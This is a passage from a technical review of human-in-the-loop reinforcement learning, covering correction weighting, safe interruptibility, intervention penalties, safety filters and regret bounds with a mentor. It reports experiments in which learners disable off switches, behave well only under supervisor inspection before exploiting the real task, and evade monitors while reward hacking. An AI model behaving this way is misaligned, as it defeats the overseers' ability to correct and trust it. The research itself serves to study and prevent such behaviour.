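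The participants in the *Q-OIL* study often left the robot further from success than when they took over, so a learner needs some way to tell which corrections to trust. SiLRI, the method of Zhao, Jin and colleagues, uses agreement between corrections as the test. It fits an average human action $\bar{a}(s)$ and a spread $\sigma(s)$ to the human data, and asks the policy to satisfy

$$\|\pi_L(s)-\bar{a}(s)\| \le \kappa\,\sigma(s),$$

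where $\kappa$ sets how strict the limit is. People picked up the knot in much the same way each time, so the learner has to stay close to them there. They varied much more when hanging it on the hook, so there the learner can rely more on its own value estimates. In practice the system limits the squared distance to $6\sigma + 0.1$, where each of an arm movement's six components lies between −1 and 1. A spread of 0.02 gives a limit of 0.22, and a spread of 0.2 gives 1.3.

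A learned weight $\lambda(s)$ enforces the limit. The policy minimises

$$\frac{-Q(s,\pi_L(s)) + \lambda(s)\,\|\pi_L(s)-\bar{a}(s)\|^2}{1+\lambda(s)}.$$

The weight on imitation, $\lambda$, grows while the policy is outside the limit and shrinks towards zero once it is inside. Imitation counts three times as much as value when $\lambda$ = 3 and not at all when $\lambda$ = 0.

After an hour of training, SiLRI hung the knot every time. The researchers also trained the robot to push a T-shaped block, once with a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps on average, and once with an unskilled one, who needed 125. SiLRI's success rate stayed around 74 per cent, while HG-DAgger's averaged 63 per cent and varied much more between operators. When the researchers fixed the weight at 0.5 in another task, the robot learned just as fast at first but got worse as poor corrections accumulated.

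Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, apply the same idea to each part of a movement separately. An operator may be consistent about how far the elbow bends and careless about the angle of the wrist. BEE starts from a pretrained robot model, predicts how a person would correct its proposal, and limits

$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i-\hat{a}_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\hat{a}_i$ is the predicted correction for component $i$, $\sigma_i$ its spread and $D$ the number of components. A deviation of 0.1 adds 4 to the sum if the spread is 0.05, and 0.44 if the spread is 0.15. In a phone-charging task, the spread of human corrections did differ about threefold between the arm's joints.

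BEE averaged 91.2 per cent success across three real tasks and one simulated one, compared with 57.5 per cent for a method that replaced the model's proposal with the human's correction. The gap was widest in hanging up a snack packet, at 85 against 22 per cent, and people controlled 17 per cent of the training steps with BEE, compared with 62 per cent with the other method. Using the raw corrections as targets for the policy also worked much worse than BEE in that task.

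BEE did even worse there when the network that predicts corrections was not given the model's proposal, although Guo and colleagues recommend withholding it. The two are compatible because Guo and colleagues' network directly determines what the robot does, while BEE uses its prediction only to limit a policy that also learns from reward. Guo and colleagues' theorem also concerns the best possible function, which a small network trained on a few corrections may not learn.

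Near a catastrophe, disagreement between human corrections is a risky way to decide how far to trust them. People's corrections may vary because several actions are equally good, because the task is fiddly, or because an emergency is hard to handle. In the last case, SiLRI and BEE give the learner the most freedom where a mistake would be worst. Averaging corrections can also mislead the learner, because if half the operators steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average correction goes straight into it.

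ReF-HIL can avoid that problem. It learns to score each action by how close the action is to what people did, and the score can have more than one peak. The learner may choose any action that scores at least 90 per cent as high as a reference action learned from successful human behaviour. If an action scores lower, the system reduces its value and pulls the policy back. On five real tasks, robots reached 90 per cent success after 18 to 63 minutes of training, and their final success rates were between 91.7 and 100 per cent.

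### Doing better than the expert

A learner that only copies its expert can smooth out the expert's random errors, but it has no evidence that a different approach would work better. A task reward provides that evidence. The learner can then surpass the expert if its update lets it move away from the expert's actions and the gate lets it try alternatives. Under the cautious driver who never allowed overtaking, the learner could not try overtaking and so could not find out whether it earned more reward.

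Most of the improvement so far has been in speed. HIL-SERL's robots took an average of 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 for cloned policies, and its developers say the robots were faster than humans on almost all tasks. SiLRI inserted a USB plug and closed a bin faster than its human operators. GAINS finished its two real tasks in fewer steps than the human demonstrations. In the *Q-OIL* study, the trained policies chose actions at least as good as the human corrections in the same states.

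However, if the reward leaves out safety, a faster learner may be more dangerous. *OHP-RL* describes a robot that had to press a bell from above and earned a reward only for pressing it. Without a preference for the human's corrections, the robot rushed to make contact and often moved sideways near the bell, which could tip it over.

OHP-RL lets the human's preference fade as the learner improves. The strength of the preference in a given state moves towards

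$$\sigma\big(Q(s,a_E)-Q(s,a_L)\big),$$

where $a_L$ is the learner's current choice. It is 0.73 when the learner's action looks 1 point worse than the human's, and 0.12 when it looks 2 points better. This lets a learner outgrow a mediocre expert, but it also means that an overestimated shortcut can weaken the correction meant to prevent it.

### How many of these tests concern harm

Very few of the robot experiments measure harm. Researchers scored the 37 tasks in HIL-SERL (12), SiLRI (8), Q-OIL (8), BEE (4) and ReF-HIL (5) by success, speed and human effort. GAINS adds six tasks, and Zhang and colleagues also counted safety violations in the four simulated ones. Spencer and colleagues measured collisions, but with a toy-sized car. HACO, proxy value propagation and predictive preference learning are closer to the problem of high-risk states because their experts intervene to prevent crashes,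 though mostly in simulated traffic.

Experts also correct stalled robots far more often than dangerous ones. BEE's estimate of how much people agree is less reliable where corrections are sparse. If an expert has had to prevent a particular accident only twice, the estimate for that situation is little more than a guess.

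## Whether the learner comes to rely on the expert or to avoid correction

When an expert overrides a learner, some of the learner's choices never take effect. Depending on how the learner updates its value estimates, it may ignore the overrides, come to rely on them, or move towards states where they are rarer.

Suppose a learner chooses between two doors, with no discounting. Behind door A it can take an action worth 10, but nine times in ten the expert replaces that action with one worth 2. Door B gives 5. In Q-learning, a door's value is that of the best action behind it, so the learner values A at 10 and chooses it, although A returns only 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 on average. In Sarsa, a related method, a door's value depends on the action that comes next. If the learner uses the executed action, it values A at 2.8 and chooses B. If the expert intervened only half the time, A would average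 6 and the Sarsa learner would choose A, so its choice depends partly on the expert's presence.

That is desirable if the action worth 10 is dangerous and door B leads somewhere safe, but much less so if door B leads to a room the expert cannot see into.

### Separating the chosen action from the executed one

The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that the environment carries out whatever action the learner chooses. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop that assumption. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds $P_A(a|\pi,s)$, the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the learner's policy is $\pi$. When an expert sometimes takes control, $P_A$ is the behaviour policy. Because $P_A$ can depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who examines the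 learner's neural network before letting it act. It can represent accidents too, such as a damaged motor that no longer carries out the chosen action.

The simplest way to train in such an environment is to maximise reward directly:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \quad\text{with each } a_t \text{ drawn from } P_A(\cdot|\pi,s_t).$$

Evolution strategies do this. They try many variants of a policy and move towards those that scored well, without asking why. The other three methods learn action values by moving $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, and they differ only in the next action $a'$:

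$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Q-learning:} \quad & a' = \arg\max_{a} Q(s',a)\\
\text{virtual Sarsa:} \quad & a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s')\\
\text{empirical Sarsa:} \quad & a' \sim P_A(\cdot|\pi,s')
\end{aligned}$$

Virtual Sarsa uses the action the learner would take, and empirical Sarsa uses the action the system executes. Without overrides, the two are the same.

The Q-learning target does not include the expert's influence, $P_A$. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning therefore converges to the policy that would be best if nobody overrode it. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same policy as its exploration fades. Direct reward maximization finds the policy that is best given the expert's overrides.

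They also distinguish two ways a learner could benefit from evading an expert. It could move to states where overrides constrain it less, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch. Or it could shape its policy so the expert does not object, for example by looking harmless under inspection.

| Method | Value of door A | Can training favour less supervised states? | Can training favour a policy that looks acceptable? |
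|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward maximization | 2.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Q-learning | 10 | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | 2.8 | Yes | No |

Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but chooses its current action as if no one would override it, so behind door A it would still propose the action worth 10.

The learner may also never settle on a policy. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, the learner can stop and collect 2, stop and lose 2, or collect 1 and choose again, with $\gamma$ = 0.9. The supervisor intervenes only if the learner is certain to choose again, and then forces it to stop and lose 2. If there is any chance that the learner will stop, choosing again is worth at least 2.8, so it should always choose again. But once it always does, choosing again is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 and stopping with 2 is better, so no policy is consistent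 with its own values.

### The robot that stayed indoors

The study of this problem began with a simpler case in Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). A warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a human has to shut down the robot outside and carry it in, which earns the robot nothing. The average reward for going out is therefore about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

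Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up acting as though nobody will interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and ordinary Sarsa does not. A small change to Sarsa, called virtual Sarsa, fixes this by updating from the action the learner's own policy would have taken. Deleting the interrupted runs doesn't solve the problem, because if a supervisor steps in only when a trip is going badly, the remaining runs will make every trip look good.

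The proofs depend on conditions that matter a great deal near a catastrophe. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is correct and that the learner can get from any state to any other. The second assumption excludes permanent harm. The learner must also execute every action in every state infinitely often, so interruptions must sometimes fail. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, an interruption fails with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a state. This probability falls to 1 per cent by the 10,000th visit, but about 200 interruptions would have failed by then.

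If the gate blocks a fatal action every time, as it should, the theorem no longer applies, because the learner never sees what the action leads to and can only guess its value. This may be why the EGPO learner drove at the road's edge to provoke takeovers even though its training method was off-policy.

### What the learners did in experiments

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents the interruption problem as a small game. A robot crosses a warehouse through a corridor where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends. A button off the direct route disables the interruptions. A2C, which learns from its current policy's actions, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored it.

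Leike and colleagues' companion game shows the drawback of that indifference. The robot can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random. Langlois and Everitt ran their four methods on slightly modified versions of both games. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, because they ignore changes to their actions whether those changes come from a supervisor or from damage. Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch.

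The results also contradict the common explanation that off-policy methods ignore overrides and on-policy methods respond to them. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning, which is off-policy. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, are harder to classify. REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, behaved differently from all the others in a test where the environment favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. Langlois and Everitt leave a full account of it to later work.

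Their most informative experiment lets the learner choose whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. One time in ten, it gets the opposite of what it chose. Completing the task as intended earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. Before the learner acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the learner receives a penalty of 3. Each method learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The averages below follow from the rules of the game.

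| Method | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

The evolution strategy scored higher than the 1.8 an honest policy would average, because it behaved well only where the supervisor looked. Its training included no instruction to deceive anyone. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their terrible scores, because the supervisor can see at once that the reward is flawed. That is a good argument as long as someone is there to abort the task.

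### Which action the system records

Q-learning can lose its indifference to interruptions if the system records the action the learner chose instead of the one that was executed. Suppose the expert overrides the learner behind door A nine times in ten, and each time the system records that the learner took the action worth 10 and received 2. Q-learning then treats the override as part of the environment, values the action at 2.8, and picks door B. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow updated on the executed action, and they report that its indifference to interruptions depended on this change.

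Updates that sum several observed rewards before adding a value estimate have a similar effect, because the sum includes rewards received after an override. With a two-step update, the value of door A is 2.8 again. Leike and colleagues switched this feature off for that reason. An "off-policy" label is therefore weak evidence that the expert's overrides won't affect the values a method learns.

Recording the proposed action is the right choice if the override represents damage, because the learner should then learn to avoid it. With this change, Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky.

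### The trouble with a price on interventions

A learner that ignores overrides has no incentive to avoid supervision, but it also has no incentive to stop proposing actions that the reward favours but the expert blocks, so the expert can never stop supervising. The obvious response is to make each intervention count against the learner, as EGPO does with a limit and RLIF with a penalty.

In the two-door example, a penalty of 1 per override lowers the average value of proposing the action worth 10 from 2.8 to 1.9. Proposing the action worth 2 is now slightly better, so the learner no longer needs correcting behind door A. But suppose a door C leads to the same action worth 10 in a room the expert can't see. Without the penalty, Q-learning values A and C equally at 10. With the penalty recorded against the proposal, A falls to 2 and C stays at 10, which gives the learner a reason to avoid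 the expert by choosing C.

The learner can reduce its penalty for corrections by avoiding the danger, avoiding the expert, or finding a harmful action that the expert fails to recognise, as the Road Runner learner did with its Blocker. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that when a model was penalised each time a monitor flagged it, the model learned to evade the monitor and kept exploiting its reward.

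Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how much a learner relies on its expert and what effect penalizing corrections has. Their expert is an automatic filter that makes the smallest correction needed to keep a simulated drone within its limits. The drone earns up to 250 points for following a figure of eight that runs slightly outside the permitted area, so the reward favours some movements that the filter prevents. The learner updates on the actions it proposes, and its reward is reduced in proportion to the square of each correction's size.

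| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a small penalty, the learner could barely fly without the filter. A penalty weight of 10 removed this dependence with almost no loss of performance, although returns without the filter varied widely (a standard deviation of 50). But the return measures only how well the drone follows the path. Without the filter, every version broke the safety limits, even those that could follow the path on their own, though heavier penalties made violations less frequent.

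Later designs try to limit the distortion that penalties can cause. *Res-HIL* (2026) penalises the steps just before a human takeover, but only for the first few takeovers in an episode, so that the penalties do not outweigh the task reward.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, keep the penalty out of the reward. They argue that takeovers partly reflect an operator's habits and attention, and that a penalty in the reward would change which policy is best. Their system, WHIRL, trains a robot hand and learns to predict whether the operator will take over at the next step. It uses this prediction to adjust the policy but not to estimate values, a separation much like Q-OIL's two critics. This keeps an operator's quirks from spreading back through the values to much earlier decisions. The quirks still affect the policy, because it weighs expected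 reward against the chance of a takeover one step ahead. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a more or less cautious operator might require recalibration.

### A reward that agrees with the expert

The dilemma arises because the expert objects to an action that earns a reward of 10. If that action also does damage that the designers would score at −100, an accurate reward for it is −90. Q-learning then learns to choose door B whether or not anyone is watching, and ignoring overrides does no harm.

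Designers often bring in an expert because they could not write such a reward. Even when they can, if the gate works perfectly, the learner never experiences the damage, so the −90 has to come from a label on the blocked action. *RLVP* (2026) recommends penalising specific actions that a program can check, such as running a destructive command, and never penalising a lack of progress. It also warns against letting the penalty become the main signal, because the easiest way to avoid every penalty is to do nothing. A rule that applies to the command works in every room, including those the expert can't see. Where only the expert can recognise the danger, actions are labelled only where the expert is looking, so the learner still has an incentive to choose door C.

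### Leaving the gate in place

Another answer is to accept the reliance and never remove the expert. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show when this doesn't reduce the reward a safe policy can earn. Their filter, like a shield, replaces an action only if letting it through could leave the system with no sure way to avoid failure. If a learner uses the same filter in training and afterwards, its best policy earns as much as the best policy that never fails. In tests with a simulated car, a filter that checked each action by simulating a safe stop afterwards allowed no violations in two tasks, with five training runs each. Final scores matched or exceeded those of learners without a filter. A filter that needed less computation, based on learned value estimates, let some violations through.

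The guarantee covers the learner and the filter together. An unsafe proposal receives the same reward as its safe substitute, so the learner can keep making unsafe proposals forever and still count as optimal. In practice, it may learn to avoid some of them. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robot policies that were trained and deployed with the same filter and learned to avoid unnecessary overrides.

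The theorem requires a filter that is perfect, intervenes only when necessary and never changes. A human expert does not meet these conditions, because people tire and grow more tolerant. Still, for high-risk states, a learner that ignores overrides and keeps the filter is probably a better choice than one that is penalized for each intervention and then works alone. If the filter fails, though, the learner that ignored overrides has little protection.

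### Checking the steps that nobody corrected

The intervention rate can fall because the learner has become safer or because it has become harder to catch, and designers can tell which only by examining steps on which nobody intervened. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections, which would give the learner a constant incentive to behave as if someone were watching. If inspectors check one time in twenty, the penalty for getting caught has to exceed 100 to make door C worth less than door B, because a penalty of exactly 100 lowers door C's expected value to 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5, the same as door B's. The learner must also be unable to predict the inspections.

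Penalising the learner for what inspectors find also trains it to evade them, so it makes sense to reserve some audits for measurement only. If one in 1,000 uncorrected steps hides something harmful, a random sample of 2,000 such steps has an 86 per cent chance of including at least one that does. The auditor still has to recognise it, ideally using information that the expert did not have.

The most direct check is to test the learner with the expert absent. In another of Leike and colleagues' games, a supervisor is present in half the episodes and deducts 30 points for taking a shortcut. The learner can observe whether the supervisor is present. Both A2C and Rainbow took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent. Rainbow's indifference to the off switch did not prevent this, because this supervisor changes the reward instead of overriding actions.

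Yin and colleagues tested their robot hand with the takeover pedal disabled and the operator present only for emergency stops. It succeeded in 122 of 130 attempts, compared with 93 for a similar system that did not predict takeovers. The size of the gap is uncertain because one operator trained each system once per task, but the test shows that the robot could work without the operator taking over.

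Such a test has to take place in a simulator when the learner is near a catastrophe. In Langlois and Everitt's experiment, the evolution strategy passed that kind of test and then exploited the real task.

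## Guarantees when some errors cannot be undone

A proof can cover situations that never arise in tests like these, as long as its assumptions hold. EGPO's theorem bounds the risk during training, but it does not show that the learner will perform well or need the expert less over time. Other theorists have tried to prove both for environments where a single wrong action can do permanent damage.

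### Heaven or Hell

Suppose a learner must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, the other to a state that gives 0, and the learner can never leave either state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The learner has no evidence about which action is better, so it has to guess. Over a million steps, it earns on average about 500,000 less reward than a learner that knows the right action. A better learning algorithm would not help, because the learner gets its first evidence only after making a choice it cannot undo.

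Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same argument with two environments. In one, action $a$ earns 1 every time and action $b$ leads to a trap with no reward. In the other, the effects of the two actions are swapped. A learner that does well in one must do badly in the other. Kosoy adds that algorithms with guarantees for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring.

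Most theorists assume that every mistake is recoverable. Some reset the learner after each episode, while others assume that it can get from any state to any other, as Orseau and Armstrong do in their work on interruptions. Designers can also give the learner safety rules in advance, as with a shield. If none of these approaches is possible, the learner needs an expert it can ask for help.

### Regret against a mentor

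Theorists often call the expert a mentor, who in these models acts only when the learner asks. Safety alone is too low a standard for the learner. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (2025), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that stays safe by never moving.

Plaut and colleagues therefore compare the learner's total reward over $T$ steps with the mentor's. The difference is the learner's regret:

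$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s_t^m,\pi^m(s_t^m)) - r(s_t,a_t)\,\big].$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, $s_t^m$ is the state the mentor would reach by acting alone from the same start, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the learner's state and action. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the regret is $T-1$, almost the maximum. Some theorists instead compare the learner only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that measure, a learner in Hell has almost no regret, because no policy can earn reward there.

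The first goal is for regret to grow more slowly than $T$, so that the average loss per step approaches zero. A learner could achieve this by asking the mentor at every step, so Plaut and colleagues also require the number of queries to grow more slowly than $T$. The fraction of steps on which the learner asks then approaches zero, which is what they mean by self-sufficiency. If queries grow as $T^{5/6}$, for example, the learner asks on about 10 per cent of steps in a run of a million, 3 per cent in a run of a billion and 1 per cent in a run of a trillion. The total number of queries still rises without limit, so the mentor never becomes entirely unnecessary.

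### When the learner asks

The learner has a default algorithm that predicts what the mentor would do. In one version, the algorithm assigns a weight to each candidate policy. When the mentor answers one of the learner's randomly timed questions, it multiplies by about 0.37 the weight of every policy that would have given a different answer, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. If policies with 80 per cent of the weight would stop, the algorithm proposes stopping with probability 0.8.

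Each step then runs as follows.

1. The learner observes the state, and the default algorithm proposes an action.
2. The system searches the stored answers for states in which the mentor chose that same action, and measures the distance to the nearest one.
3. If the distance is greater than a threshold $\varepsilon$, the learner asks. It carries out the mentor's action and stores the state with the answer.
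4. Otherwise, the learner carries out the proposed action.
5. On randomly chosen steps, the system also uses the mentor's answer to update the default algorithm. If the state is familiar, the learner's own action still goes ahead, as in DAgger.

For example, the state of a delivery robot might consist of its speed and its distance from the nearest person, both on a scale from 0 to 1, with $\varepsilon$ set at 0.01. The mentor has already told it to continue when its speed was 0.3 and its distance was 0.8. If the robot is now at the same speed and a distance of 0.805, it may continue without asking. At a distance of 0.2, it has to ask. If the mentor then tells it to stop, it may stop without asking the next time it is in that state, but it has to ask again if it proposes to continue. This rule depends on the proposed action as well as the state, whereas practical novelty gates usually measure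 only how unfamiliar the state is.

### Why the mentor's advice has to carry over

Storing answers is useful only if advice for one state is also good advice for similar states. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization. Let $\mu_t(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at step $t$ by taking action $a$ in state $s$, given that none has happened so far. They assume that for any two states $s$ and $s'$,

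$$|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))| \le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

The left-hand side is how much the chance of a catastrophe changes when the agent does in $s$ what the mentor would do in $s'$. If $L$ is 0.5 and the states are 0.01 apart, using the mentor's action from $s'$ adds at most 0.005 to that chance. Step 4 of the algorithm relies on this bound. The default algorithm may have predicted the mentor wrongly, but it has proposed an action that the mentor chose in a state no more than $\varepsilon$ away, so the mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the chance of a catastrophe.

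The paper's example is a spot on an X-ray. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres probably carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one should apply to the other. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, the assumption could fail for an encoding that recorded only size. The researchers reply that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. That is true, but its designer would have to know about the jump beforehand, and the mentor is often there to supply such knowledge.

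*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that local generalization is not enough by itself. Without a further assumption, a learner whose number of queries grows more slowly than $T$ is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, $L$ is 1, and the learner asks about 1,000 sections. It guesses wrongly in about half of the rest. Each wrong action carries a risk of only about 1 in 40,000, but the learner takes some 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

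The additional assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the learner knows and that is not too flexible. A standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of states for which policies in the class can produce every possible assignment of two actions. The rule "stop if a person is closer than $c$", with $c$ unknown, has a VC dimension of 1, because no value of $c$ makes the robot stop for a distant person and continue towards a near one. In the example with independent sections, the dimension equals the number of sections and has no upper limit.

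A guarantee based on finite VC dimension also requires the environment to be "$\sigma$-smooth", meaning that no set of states is ever more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under some fixed distribution. This keeps the states from being exactly those where the learner would make mistakes. The guarantee doesn't need this condition if it uses the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of flexibility, instead.

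### Three reductions

A reduction turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another. Plaut and colleagues use three reductions to turn a method for ordinary prediction into a method for achieving high reward.

The first starts with a prediction algorithm that learns the right answer after every step, and gives it answers on only $k$ random steps out of $T$. If the original algorithm makes at most $R(k)$ mistakes in $k$ steps, the new one is expected to make at most

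$$\frac{T}{k}\,R(k)$$

mistakes in $T$ steps. With answers on one step in ten, the learner may repeat a mistake about ten times before a correction arrives.

The second reduction adds the familiarity check. Each mistake now adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk of catastrophe, so the total added risk is at most $L\varepsilon$ times the number of mistakes. The check also requires more queries, because the stored answers have to cover the whole region the learner visits. In $n$ dimensions, the number of queries is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^n$, so a smaller threshold $\varepsilon$ makes each mistake safer but requires more help.

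Theorem 6 combines the two. With $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$, the added risk and the number of queries are at most of the order of

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{added risk:} \quad & L\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}\,(d\log T+\sigma^+),\\
\text{queries:} \quad & T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\,\big(d+\sigma^+ +\mathbb{E}[D^n]\big).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $d$ is the VC or Littlestone dimension, and $D$ is the greatest distance between any two states the learner visits. The term $\sigma^+$ is $1/\sigma$ with the VC dimension and zero with the Littlestone dimension. The added risk is a total for the whole run. It approaches zero as the planned length of the run increases, because the designers choose a smaller $\varepsilon$ for a longer run, but it does not fall during a run.

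The third reduction gets from safety to reward without changing the algorithm. It splits the regret by asking what the mentor would have earned in the learner's states:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t^m,\pi^m(s_t^m)) - r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))\Big]}_{\text{being in worse states}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t)) - r(s_t,a_t)\Big]}_{\text{choosing worse actions}}.$$

A learner in Hell has all its regret in the first part, since no action would help it there. Plaut and colleagues limit that part by using the fact that their learner never observes $\mu$ and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its behaviour is therefore the same whatever counts as a catastrophe, so the limit on added risk holds for every suitable definition at once. Defining catastrophe in terms of the chance of moving into particular states then limits how far the learner's states can drift from the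 mentor's. In the worst case the drift happens at the start and affects all $T$ steps, so the first part of the regret is at most $T$ times the added risk. The second part is at most the number of mistakes.

Adding the two gives Theorem 10, for environments in which some states may be unreachable from others:

$$\text{Regret} \in O\Big(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}(d\log T+\sigma^+)\Big),$$

with the same limit on queries as before. To the researchers' knowledge, this is the first guarantee for such environments in which average regret always approaches zero. It answers a question that the 2024 paper, which covered only safety, had left open.

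### A million steps

For the delivery robot, $n$ is 2. If $T$ is a million and we leave out all the constants, logarithms and other factors, $k$ is 100,000, the learner makes about 10 mistakes, and each adds 0.01 to the risk. The total added risk is then 0.1, and the regret is about 100,000 out of a possible million. The table shows how these figures change with the number of dimensions. The last column treats a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels as a state with one dimension per pixel.

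| | 2 dimensions | 10 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold $\varepsilon$ | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.997 |
| Queries in a million steps | 100,000 | 534,000 | 998,000 |
| Added risk of catastrophe | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.998 |
| Length of run at which queries fall to one step in ten | $10^6$ | $10^{22}$ | $10^{8194}$ |

At ten steps a second, $10^{22}$ steps would take about 32 trillion years. For raw camera images, the guarantee allows the learner to query the expert almost all the time. These are upper limits, and real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so a learner might need far fewer queries in practice. But pixel differences are a poor measure of similarity. A distant pedestrian may change five pixels, while a passing cloud changes all of them, so two images with almost identical pixels may require opposite actions. A system with a camera would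 need a compact encoding that keeps such images apart.

The omitted factors weaken the limits further. With a VC dimension of 5, $d\log T$ is about 69, which raises the limit on the robot's added risk from 0.1 to 6.9. That limit is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. Even if every remaining constant were 1, it would take about $10^{20}$ steps to get back to 0.1. The theorem is good evidence that safe learning with a diminishing amount of help is possible in principle, but it gives no usable safety figure for a run of realistic length.

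The 2026 paper reduced the number of mentor queries compared with the 2024 algorithm. In two dimensions, the 2024 rates give about 251,000 queries over a million steps, although the added risk is slightly lower, at 0.06.

### Learners that can outdo the mentor

Plaut and colleagues' learner never uses rewards, so it cannot discover that it could do better than its mentor. Kosoy's learner can discover this in a setting called delegative reinforcement learning. At each step, it either acts itself or delegates to an advisor and observes what the advisor does. Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, so the learner has to improve on a mediocre advisor.

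The advisor must be "$\epsilon$-sane", meaning that in every state they never enter a trap and choose an optimal action with probability greater than $\epsilon$. An advisor who picks the best action only 2 per cent of the time and otherwise takes harmless but useless actions would qualify with $\epsilon$ = 0.01. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action cannot lead into a trap, because a sane advisor never enters one. Otherwise, the learner lets the advisor choose the action.

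Kosoy's bounds depend on how far ahead the learner looks. With a discount factor of 0.999999, and ignoring all other factors, they allow about 32 delegations and a loss of about 3 per cent of the best possible reward. But one of the ignored factors grows with the number of hypotheses, and with 100 hypotheses it multiplies both figures by at least 1,000, so the bound on lost reward no longer rules out any loss. The proof also requires a finite number of states. Plaut and colleagues object that the result describes what happens as the learner looks further ahead, and does not show that its average regret falls over time.

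Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, remove the restriction to finitely many states. Their learner assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world. It selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds $\beta$, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value among them. Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A bold policy has values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in the three models, and a cautious one has values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. With $\beta$ = 0.85, the learner considers only the first two models and chooses the bold policy. With $\beta$ = 0.95, it considers all three and chooses the cautious one.

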